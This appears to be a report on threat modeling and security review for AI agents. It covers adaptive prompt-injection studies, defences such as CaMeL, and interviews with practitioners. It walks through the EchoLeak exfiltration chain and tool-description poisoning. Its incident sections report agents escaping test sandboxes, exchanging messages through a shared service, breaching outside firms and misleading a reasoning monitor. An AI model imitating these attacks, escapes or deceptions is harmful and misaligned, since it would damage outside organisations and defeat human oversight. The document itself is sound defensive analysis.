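Testers usually write a fixed set of attacks before they see the defence. A real attacker studies the defence first and can revise an attack that fails. Kurakin and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Nasr, Carlini and others had a language model repeatedly revise its attacks against twelve published defences. The attack success rate rose from nearly zero to over 90%.

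Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, have since built a stronger attacker. It consists of 16 agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see the best attacks found so far. Each agent gets 20 tries, for a total of 320 per scenario. The researchers ran it on 100 simulated tasks in November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model:

| Model under attack | Scenarios hijacked within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
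|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attackers' success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 13% within 150 tries to 34% within 320. If every try had the same chance of success, the rate within 320 tries would have been about 26%. The attackers may have been learning as they went, although part of the difference could be chance with only 100 scenarios. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same kind of calculation overestimated the attacker's success rate. A team therefore can't safely extrapolate from a short test, because the estimate could be too low or too high.

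Test results also depend on the attacker's ability. When the three weaker Gemini models attacked it, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack for 150 tries. A test result can therefore become outdated when a better attacking model comes out, even if the product hasn't changed.

The planted instructions in this study asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose such actions to measure whether a model ignores strangers' instructions, not whether it recognises a dangerous request. That is a reasonable way to isolate the weakness, but attack success rates for theft or sabotage could be lower. The researchers also turned off Google's external defences. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, they hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using a weaker attacker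 and only 25 tries.

Companies' own recent figures look much better. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's July 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 5 (its system card) says that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 tries, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the model's robustness at 97.13% against attacks in outside content and 99.99% against direct attacks. The 97.13% figure is the relevant one for most agents.

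These figures probably reflect real progress. They are also consistent with the much higher rates Kurakin and colleagues found, because 15 tries with existing attacks are a much easier test than 320 tries by an adaptive team of agents.

Two tests of Claude Code's auto mode gave very different results. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. By the rule of thumb for rare failures, 720 runs without a success put the attack success rate below about 0.4% for those scenarios. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this product and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. His attack never told the agent to do anything harmful, so a test that only plants malicious instructions wouldn't have included it.

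### Training and filtering the model

The most direct response is to train a model to ignore injected instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this made attacks on Gemini succeed less often without much effect on ordinary tasks, but added that no model is completely immune. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) described an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses before wider deployment, partly because its latest models had already saturated the usual tests. The model's developer does this training, so a product team doesn't have to, but the team can't inspect it or fix it. Meta trained SecAlign 70B specifically to resist prompt injection, and participants in the Gray Swan competition still attacked it successfully at least 217 times.

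A filter is meant to recognise malicious text or a suspicious tool call before it does any damage. *CT0* (2026) tested one on 95 published attacks from the competition. It blocked none of 28 harmless controls, so it had little effect on usefulness, but it caught only 25 of the attacks. For Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards reduced attack success over 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%. This reduction is worthwhile but too small to justify giving the agent access to a bank account.

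A stricter filter would catch more attacks but stop more legitimate work. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a second model in front of each tool call, therefore measures both task success and attack success. The shop should do the same, perhaps by mixing its 300 malicious tickets with ordinary ones and counting how many customers get the help they asked for.

### Limiting what the system can do

Other defences assume that the model may follow a stranger's instruction, and restrict what happens next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the agent's plan from the untrusted data it handles. The email assistant would work roughly like this:

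1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program, which finds the plumber's latest email, takes the invoice and sends it to the accountant.
2. If the program needs information from inside an email, such as the amount due, a second model with no tools reads the email and returns just that value.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
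4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the security rules. One rule might forbid sending a private document to an address that came from a stranger's email.

A malicious email can still supply a false amount, but it can't add a step to the program, because the program existed before any model read the email. An attacker therefore gains nothing by rewording the email to be more persuasive, though the protection does depend on someone writing good rules.

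In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended agent. The gap would probably be larger for a product whose users often make requests like "do whatever this email asks", because no program can list those steps in advance.

CaMeL belongs to a wider group of designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who analyzed the furniture retailer's chatbot, describe six patterns. The retailer already uses one of them when it removes the customer's message before writing a refund confirmation.

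| Pattern | How it restricts untrusted text | What the product gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads their results | Any request that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent settles its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing course because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details that don't fit the permitted answers |
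| Dual model | The model with tools never sees untrusted text, and the model that reads the text has no tools | Decisions that need both the text and the tools |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps depend on the content |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes text that later steps don't need | Replies that refer back to the deleted text |

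Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with case studies, not measured attack success rates. The protection also varies by pattern. Under "plan, then execute", for example, a malicious email can't add a tool call but may still change the text of a message the agent had already planned to send.

These designs mostly assume that the user is trustworthy and the danger comes from elsewhere. In the shop, the customer who makes the request may be the attacker, so a plan based on the ticket would be no safer than the ticket. The shop would have to write the plan itself and let the ticket fill in only a few fields, as it already does for refunds.

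A designer can also trust the wrong input. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) put malicious text in the descriptions that tell a model what its tools do, which most defences treat as safe. They tested five existing defences on AgentDojo, with an agent running GPT-4o. Attacks still succeeded relatively often, even against two defences that restrict tool use. The attacks could work even if the agent never used the tool with the poisoned description.

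The researchers' defence, Tool-Guard, divides the tools into two groups and has the model plan separately with each, so a description in one group can't influence the choice of a tool in the other. In their tests, it reduced attack success to a negligible level but used about 1.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model. They inserted malicious text into about 40% of the tools, more than most attackers could manage, but they were testing their own defence on an old model.

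The shop wrote all five of its tools, so it can trust their descriptions for now. If it later connects a courier's tool, every run will include a description written by an outsider, even runs that have nothing to do with parcels. A reviewer could spot that from the design, without running any attacks.

### What tests add to a design review

Attack tests mainly check whether a fix works. Reviewers can conclude from the design that the shop should limit customer lookups, but only a test can show that the limit works in the finished product.

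The team has to test the model's resistance separately from the strength of the restriction on lookups. If the agent ignores all 300 malicious tickets, it never tries to open another customer's record, and the test provides no evidence about the restriction. For the launch record, the team therefore also requests another customer's record directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. Kurakin and colleagues recommend layered defences, and testing the layers separately shows which ones the product depends on.

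Tests can also settle arguments about usefulness. A threat model alone gives little indication of how many customers a restriction will annoy. If tests show that two designs both stop the attacks but one completes noticeably more ordinary tickets, the team has a good reason to choose that one.

However, somebody has to choose the harmful outcome before a test can check for it. Participants in the Gray Swan competition invented thousands of attacks, but the organisers had already decided what each should achieve. The organisers also planted the attack text in one place and gave the agent one turn, so the results don't cover a false rule that sits in an agent's memory for weeks. The tests in this section don't cover accidents either, such as an agent refunding the wrong item because a customer wrote an ambiguous sentence. The shop's team found both threats by thinking about the design, and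 could now write tests for them.

A test also can't show how often incidents will happen, because that depends partly on how many people attack the product. Suppose each malicious ticket has an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding. If the shop receives ten malicious tickets a year, it has about a 5% chance of at least one successful attack, but if it receives 1,000, the chance is over 99%. The team can estimate the 0.5% before launch, but it won't know how many malicious tickets to expect until the product has been in use for a while.

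## Agent incidents compared with what review could have found

Attack tests cover only the harms that somebody thought of in advance, so real failures are a better guide to whether reviewers think of the right harms. For each failure, it helps to ask whether anyone had already published a description of that type of threat, whether a data flow diagram would have shown it, whether a mitigation was available, and whether there is a record of anyone raising it.

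The cut-off for the first question is the failure. Launch would be the ideal cut-off, but companies keep changing products and test environments after people start using them. Using the failure is lenient because it gives reviewers extra time.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a stranger could steal data from it by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

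1. The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the human recipient. This got them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained private data. Microsoft removed outside links from answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
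4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out. Microsoft blocked images from unapproved sites, but the attacker could route the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

EchoLeak is not known to have harmed anyone, so on the available evidence it was a vulnerability rather than an incident. Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). CISA's June 2025 assessment also lists no exploitation (GCVE, 2025, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*). An attack could still have gone unnoticed, since the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

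This type of threat was well known by then. In April 2023, Johann Rehberger told Microsoft that text on a webpage could make Bing Chat leak data through an image's URL. Microsoft's fix included a list of trusted sites for images, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. EchoLeak got around the same kind of list. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

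Rehberger had also warned Microsoft about Copilot itself. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* logs his correspondence with the company. In January 2024 he reported that Copilot could put invisible text into links, and Microsoft closed the ticket as low severity the next day. In February he demonstrated a complete attack, in which a malicious email made Copilot search for other emails and hide their contents in a link. The victim still had to click the link. He advised Microsoft to stop Copilot from using tools automatically and, ideally, from showing links at all. His attack no longer worked by July, but he couldn't find out how Microsoft had fixed it.

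A data flow diagram would have shown strangers' emails and private files both entering Copilot. The path by which data leaves is easier to miss, because Copilot's answer goes to an employee inside the trust boundary. Only someone who knows that the employee's software loads images would draw an arrow from there back outside.

Microsoft evidently knew about the threat, because it had a control for almost every step of the attack. In the four-link chain from review to prevention, someone had found the threat and the company had tried to fix it, but the fix failed. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the later repair took five months, partly because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain the problem to them.

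### OpenClaw

The evidence about the OpenClaw agent, from early 2026, is weaker because the failures Deng and colleagues describe come from research, not from a customer's complaint. In one, an attacker planted a false rule in the agent's long-term memory. A STRIDE analyst whose diagram included the memory as a data store would have considered tampering, and OWASP's list of agent risks includes memory poisoning. The team could have restricted what the agent saved.

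The other failure began with a basic security check and ended in firewall changes and a complete outage. A diagram could show that the agent was able to change the firewall, but not what would lead it to do so. STPA would have been more useful because analysts use it to identify when each command would be unsafe. Requiring a person to approve firewall changes would have been an obvious precaution, although that person might have approved these changes.

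### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. A malicious dataset had run code on one of the company's servers, and the agent system had then collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

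OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains how the agents got out. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent had an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but it could install software through Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran on its own network. Many tasks were probably impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They left messages for each other in Artifactory, used flaws in it to reach the internet, and found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed.

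OpenAI invited the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

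Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days. Lorica (2026) points out in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* that most of them led nowhere, but the agents kept trying until they found a combination of ordinary weaknesses that worked. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the remedies are old, such as isolating whatever executes code and using short-lived credentials.

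Two systems failed, and somebody could have reviewed the design of each. Hugging Face's servers processed datasets from outside, and two features allowed a dataset to run code. Those datasets crossed a trust boundary, and analysts using STRIDE are supposed to examine such flows. Hugging Face closed both routes afterwards. Its disclosure doesn't mention any earlier warning about them.

OpenAI had considered the danger of uncontrolled network access and had controls meant to prevent it. But a diagram of the test environment would have shown many supposedly separate agents connected to one service, Artifactory, that could fetch things from outside. A reviewer could have seen that this gave the agents both a route to the internet and a way to communicate with each other. The flaws in Artifactory were unknown, but a reviewer could still have asked what would happen if it failed. OpenAI has since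 removed Artifactory from that environment.

OpenAI's staff also had several warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
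- On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving new agents the shared password, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

The agents were back on the internet on July 8. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about but kept the shared service, and the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the messages. These dates come from OpenAI alone. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response or check the claims in OpenAI's report.

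### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

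- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
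- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abandon its task.

A reviewer who diagrammed the test environment from its specification would have left out the most important arrow, the internet connection, because both Anthropic and Irregular believed there wasn't one. The security assumptions in a STRIDE review can be wrong in this way, so a team has to check them against the real network. That check was possible here, and Anthropic lists two other safeguards, live monitoring and clearer instructions about which systems were in scope. There is no record that anyone raised the problem, since neither company knew about it.

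A test environment therefore needs its own threat model, even if it contains only fictional companies and no customer data. An intruder might find little to steal there, but an agent running inside it can damage outside systems, as these models did. Similarly, if the online shop's team tests its refund agent with a working connection to the payment system, a test refund could pay out real money.

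Anthropic revised its explanation as it learned more. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still mostly went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

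Anthropic had already described milder versions of this behaviour in earlier models. Fixing the misconfiguration wouldn't prevent every such incident. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### The answers side by side

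| System | Was this type of threat already published? | Would a data flow diagram have shown it? | Was a mitigation available? | Did anyone raise it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Yes, by 2023 | Partly; the way out is easy to miss | Yes, answers without images or links | Yes, a similar attack in early 2024 |
| OpenClaw | Yes for the planted memory | The memory, but not the reasons for the outage | Yes, limits on memory and on firewall changes | Unknown |
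| OpenAI's test environment | Escape through a shared service, yes; cooperation on this scale, no | Yes, as a shared service with a way out | Yes, removing or splitting the service | Yes, at least three times in six weeks |
| Hugging Face's platform | Yes, running untrusted code is an old risk | Yes | Yes, isolation and narrower credentials | No warning mentioned |
| Anthropic's tests | Partly, as milder behaviour | Only if the diagram matched the real network | Yes, checking for internet access | No, neither company knew |

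A mitigation was available in every case, but that column is the least informative, because once you know how something failed, you can nearly always name a control that would have stopped it.

The last column is more useful because it shows that in the two cases with clear warnings, people had found at least part of the problem, but the company's response was too narrow. This is consistent with the interviews in which teams described struggling to follow up on threats, though two cases are too few to show how common the problem is.

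### Whether hindsight makes it look easy

These failures probably look more foreseeable in the table than they did at the time. A diagram of OpenAI's environment would have had many arrows, and the one through Artifactory stands out mainly because we know what happened. A reviewer in April would have had to choose that arrow over all the others.

Some of the answers are less likely to be biased by hindsight. Rehberger wrote his reports before EchoLeak, so he could not have adjusted them to fit it. Microsoft's decision to close his first ticket as low severity is also evidence of how the problem looked beforehand. The judgements about data flow diagrams, however, were all made after the incidents, and nobody has shown that a team using STRIDE on these systems would have reached them.

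The details of the attack were hard to predict. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that one of METR's investigators got wrong even after OpenAI's first announcement. She had expected a few agents that escaped separately and perhaps left each other an occasional note. She had also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but METR concluded that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

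If someone who already knew the outcome misjudged the mechanism, a reviewer months earlier had little chance of describing it. The reviewer wouldn't have needed to, because separating the agents from each other and from the internet would have helped whatever information the agents were looking for.

Claims about what a new safeguard would have caught deserve similar caution. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it expanded that monitoring after studying the incident. Anthropic's results are more convincing because they include failures. The classifiers behind auto mode would have blocked two of the company's three main incidents. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor.

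A fairer test of review would give reviewers old designs without telling them what happened next. Researchers could mix products that later had incidents with similar ones that didn't, and ask reviewers to rank the threats to each. If reviewers ranked the real cause of an incident near the top, without ranking many other threats just as high, that would be good evidence that review can foresee incidents.

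### Prevented incidents and uneventful agents

Published incidents are also a biased sample, because an incident that review prevented leaves no report. Suppose 100 products each have one serious flaw that is visible in the design. If review catches 90 of the flaws, the reports will come from the other ten products, and each will describe a visible flaw that the team missed. If review catches only ten, there will be more reports, but they will still all describe missed flaws. So even a long list of missed flaws can't show that review usually fails.

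Companies that look for incidents are also more likely to report them. Anthropic found its first three only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search, and the two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. A company that reports no incidents may not have searched its records.

Lists of incidents also mix researchers' demonstrations with real attacks. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the attack that Rehberger demonstrated as "realized". He had shown that the theft was possible, which is very different from a criminal stealing a company's email. Counting both as incidents would overstate the harm.

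The other missing figure is the number of agents that ran without an incident. Anthropic is unusual in giving one, but the rate depends enormously on which runs it counts:

| Runs searched | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs that might have had internet access | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | About 1 in 69 million |

The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, largely because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts with no sign of internet access. Neither rate applies to a customer-support agent, because Anthropic had told these models to attack something and had turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

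Without such a count, it's hard to judge a warning sign. Suppose 600 of 1,000 agentic products have Willison's lethal trifecta, and five of those 600 are the only products that suffer a data theft. A rule that flags every product with the trifecta would have perfect recall, because it would flag all five. But it would also flag 595 products that had no theft, so less than 1% of its warnings would be right. Someone who read only the five case histories would think the rule was far more accurate than it is. The rule could still be worth following, because removing one ability may take little work and a theft may do a lot of harm.

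### What only use can reveal

The case for learning from incidents is stronger for agents than for ordinary software. Nobody designed the message board in Artifactory. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join it the longer they were allowed to reason, and that earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for probing their surroundings. A diagram of the test environment would not show the message board, the effect of longer reasoning, or what earlier training had rewarded.

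METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A reviewer might have imagined two agents exchanging a password, but would have had little reason to expect hundreds to divide the work. A team that ran a single agent thousands of times could still have missed this behaviour, because it depended on many agents sharing a service.

An incident can also improve later tests. Anthropic admits that its testing before release "did not anticipate" its four incidents. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and couldn't be solved within its limits, but it has now built one. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they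 were in a simulation, so it's unclear what they would do on the real internet.

But a company learns from an incident only if it recognises it and responds to more than the immediate fault. OpenAI had three opportunities to do this between late May and early July. After the third, it patched the flaws that the agents had used and restarted the tests within two days. Incidents also harm outsiders. Neither Hugging Face, in OpenAI's case, nor the companies that Anthropic's models attacked had a say in how the tests were designed.

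Using agents reveals what they tend to do, while a review can limit the damage if they do something unexpected. OpenAI could have decided to keep agents from writing where other agents could read, even without predicting the message board.

### What developers should prepare in advance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which reflects many of these failures. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

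Several of the preparations would have been relevant to the cases above:

| What to prepare | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Use infrastructure once where possible, and limit agents to intended channels of communication | OpenAI's shared package repository |
| Tell agents the scope of the task and any restrictions | Anthropic's exercises, which didn't say which systems were in scope |
| Allow network access only to listed destinations, through a monitored gateway | Both companies' tests |
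| Decide in advance how to score the severity of incidents and near-misses | The alert on June 27, after which the test continued |
| Build a way to stop agents quickly, and practise using it | OpenAI's response on July 5 and afterwards |
| Give outsiders a way to report an incident | Any company whose agent attacks a stranger |

The agencies also tell developers to expect that agents will often find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, and to attack their own controls before relying on them. This is a sensible change from assuming that an obscure weakness will go unnoticed.

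The agencies wrote the advice after the incidents, so its close match with the cases isn't evidence that it works. An incident very different from these will be a better test. The preparations are mostly general enough to help in that case too, since a team can stop an agent without understanding why it misbehaved.

The definition of a near-miss may be the most useful part for a small product team. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the shop's agent tries to refund $5,000 and the $500 limit blocks it, nobody loses money, but the team should find out why the agent tried. Recording near-misses also partly corrects the selection problem, because it leaves evidence of incidents that a control prevented.

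### When an authorised agent causes harm

Existing definitions of an incident don't fit agents very well. The agencies quote NIST's cybersecurity definition, which covers events that endanger information or a computer system "without lawful authority", as well as violations of law or security policy. This definition works for a stolen password but is harder to apply to an agent that had permission to do what it did.

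OpenAI says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. It is now writing rules about which behaviours to escalate and who can stop a test.

The agencies propose a separate category, the control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, but in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, but a control incident need not involve computer security, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

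The word "uninstructed" excludes more than it first appears to. The agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions, so a successful prompt injection isn't primarily a control incident. Applied to the cases so far, the two definitions give roughly these results:

| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Arguably, as an imminent threat | No, because an attacker would give the instructions |
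| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes | Yes, if the ban on internet access counts as a limit on the task |
| The shopping agent that a merchant tricked into paying $80 for a camera | Unclear, because the buyer approved the payment | No, because the merchant supplied the instructions |
| The shop's agent refunding the wrong item by mistake | Probably not | Only if it breaks a policy and is serious enough |

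The cases in the last two rows are the most likely to cause trouble for an ordinary product team. In both, somebody loses money although no one breaks in and the agent uses only the permissions it has. A company that records only the two official categories could leave out both and conclude that its agent has had no incidents.

The shop would do better to record any event in which its agent causes harm or breaks a limit, and sort out the cause later. When a wrong refund is first discovered, the support worker may not know whether the customer lied, a stranger injected an instruction, or the agent misread the order. Asking the worker to choose a category before filing a report would probably mean fewer reports.

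## Interviews and surveys on how teams use threat modeling

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion but responded too narrowly. Interviews with practitioners help explain why teams in more ordinary settings also struggle to act on the threats they find.

Verreydt and colleagues held ten interviews with 13 practitioners between August 2022 and February 2023. The practitioners work for seven organisations in energy, finance, transport, the marine sector and government, each with thousands of employees. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the research and supplied the contacts. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) gives a longer account of the same interviews. The researchers mostly write "several" or "most participants" instead of giving counts, because percentages of 13 people would look more precise than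 they are.

### Who takes part

A typical session includes the development team, a facilitator from the security team and the product owner, who decides what the team works on next. Most sessions use STRIDE, though not necessarily by going through its table pair by pair. The 2024 paper lists architects among the main participants, but the 2023 report says they are usually absent.

Testers, operations staff, information security officers and incident responders attend threat modeling sessions less often, mainly because they don't have time. One participant's whole domain had a single security officer. Operations staff take a leading role only when the organisation buys software instead of writing it.

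Managers usually see only the results. According to the participants, some managers skip sessions because they fear the discussion will be too technical, and then have trouble interpreting the report because they missed it. This is a problem for a product like the shop's refund agent, where a manager has to accept the residual risk.

### Late starts and missing documents

Everyone agreed that threat modeling should start early, but the security teams were still working through a backlog of high-risk applications that were already live. One participant asked about these, "what can you still do, right?" Much of the threat modeling in these organisations therefore happens after launch. It is also usually done only once, although the participants overwhelmingly thought teams should repeat it.

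Choosing when to start is difficult even for a new product. A team that starts too early may not know what the product will include, and one that starts too late has too much to cover. Participants preferred several sessions of about two hours to a single long session, because teams lose interest in long ones. Some teams ask for a mandatory threat model only two weeks before they need it.

Architectural documents are often missing and, in one participant's words, "almost never up-to-date", so the team has to start the session by drawing the system. One participant called this a bit of a waste of time, but another said people mentioned components that their own teammates hadn't known about. Finding such components is useful in a security review. Agentic products have a small advantage here because the harness must give the model a current list of tools.

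Another participant complained that the time STRIDE takes grows "exponentially" with the number of data flows. That is an exaggeration if the team examines one element at a time, because each new flow in the ticket service adds three pairs, raising the total from 31 to 34 and then to 37. But discussions of how the flows interact could grow faster, and even 37 pairs are a lot for a team that releases every two weeks.

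Threat-modeling software didn't help much. Participants said the tools needed too much detail, and that developers without security knowledge might disregard the output. One participant had considered automatically creating a ticket for each threat, but worried about opening ten thousand tickets.

### Whether to make threat modeling mandatory

Most of the organisations encourage threat modeling without requiring it, except for some sensitive or business-critical applications. Participants wanted developers to choose it because they saw its value, and feared that requiring it would turn it into box-ticking. One predicted that teams facing compliance requirements would "just not write stuff down anymore". If so, a mandate could leave the company knowing less about its risks.

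But the same participants described a serious problem with leaving everything to the team, which is that whether anyone acts on the results depends on the product owner's priorities. One team reportedly ignored its recommendations because the owner didn't find them "exciting enough right now". The security team follows up on some very severe issues, but managers don't consistently follow up on the rest. Participants blamed a lack of time more than a lack of interest.

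Verreydt and colleagues report that teams are especially likely to ignore the results of threat modeling when a policy requires it. This is weak evidence against mandates, because teams that volunteer probably already care more about security. Organisations also tend to require threat modeling for high-risk applications, many of which are already live and hard to change. Teams could therefore follow up less on these applications even if the requirement didn't affect their motivation.

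Making threat modeling mandatory can also increase the number of products that improve while lowering the share of teams that act on the results. As an invented example, suppose 30 of a company's 100 teams would volunteer for a review, and 80% of those would act on the results, improving 24 products. If the company makes reviews mandatory, resentment might reduce the volunteers' rate to 60%, and perhaps only 20% of the other 70 teams would act. That would improve 32 products (18 + 14), but the overall rate would fall from 80% to 32%, and a facilitator would see a lot of box-ticking. The eight extra improved products would require 70 more reviews.

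The disagreement is partly about what threat modeling is for. Many participants liked that it taught developers to think about security, and some valued the discussion more than the report. Forcing people to attend is a poor way to teach them. But if the purpose is to stop a dangerous launch, whether somebody dealt with the threats matters more than whether the team enjoyed the meeting.

Verreydt and colleagues advise organisations to encourage security thinking in any form instead of mandating threat modeling and a strict method. The interviews support flexibility about the method better than they support making follow-up optional. A company could let teams choose their own method but require a named person to fix or accept each serious threat before launch, as the shop does. This rule could also become box-ticking if that person accepts everything without reading it, but the company would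 still know whom to ask about each threat.

### How many developers each security specialist supports

One Dutch participant said their organisation had too many development teams for the security team to support them all.

Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), part of the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a recurring study of companies' software security programmes, counts about 3,600 members of central software security groups and 270,000 developers at 130 firms, or one specialist for every 75 developers. The ratio seems to have changed little over time, although the earlier figures aren't directly comparable. Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) gives average ratios of 1:73 for that year's edition and 1:75 for the one before. These are averages of individual firms' ratios, while the 2023 figure is a ratio of totals, which large firms dominate.

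The announcement of the next edition (Black Duck, 2025) makes staffing look much better, with 11,100 "security professionals" supporting 270,000 developers, or about one for every 24. But 11,100 is also the 2023 total for the 3,600 specialists plus 7,500 "security champions", who are mostly developers, testers and other staff with an interest in security. Champions may be very helpful, but they have other jobs. The totals for specialists and developers were also the same in both years, even though the number of firms fell from 130 to 121, so these figures may not be new measurements.

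Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), the latest edition, covers 111 organisations. Together they have 223,700 developers, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec*. The mix of firms has changed since 2023, so the 1:75 ratio may be out of date.

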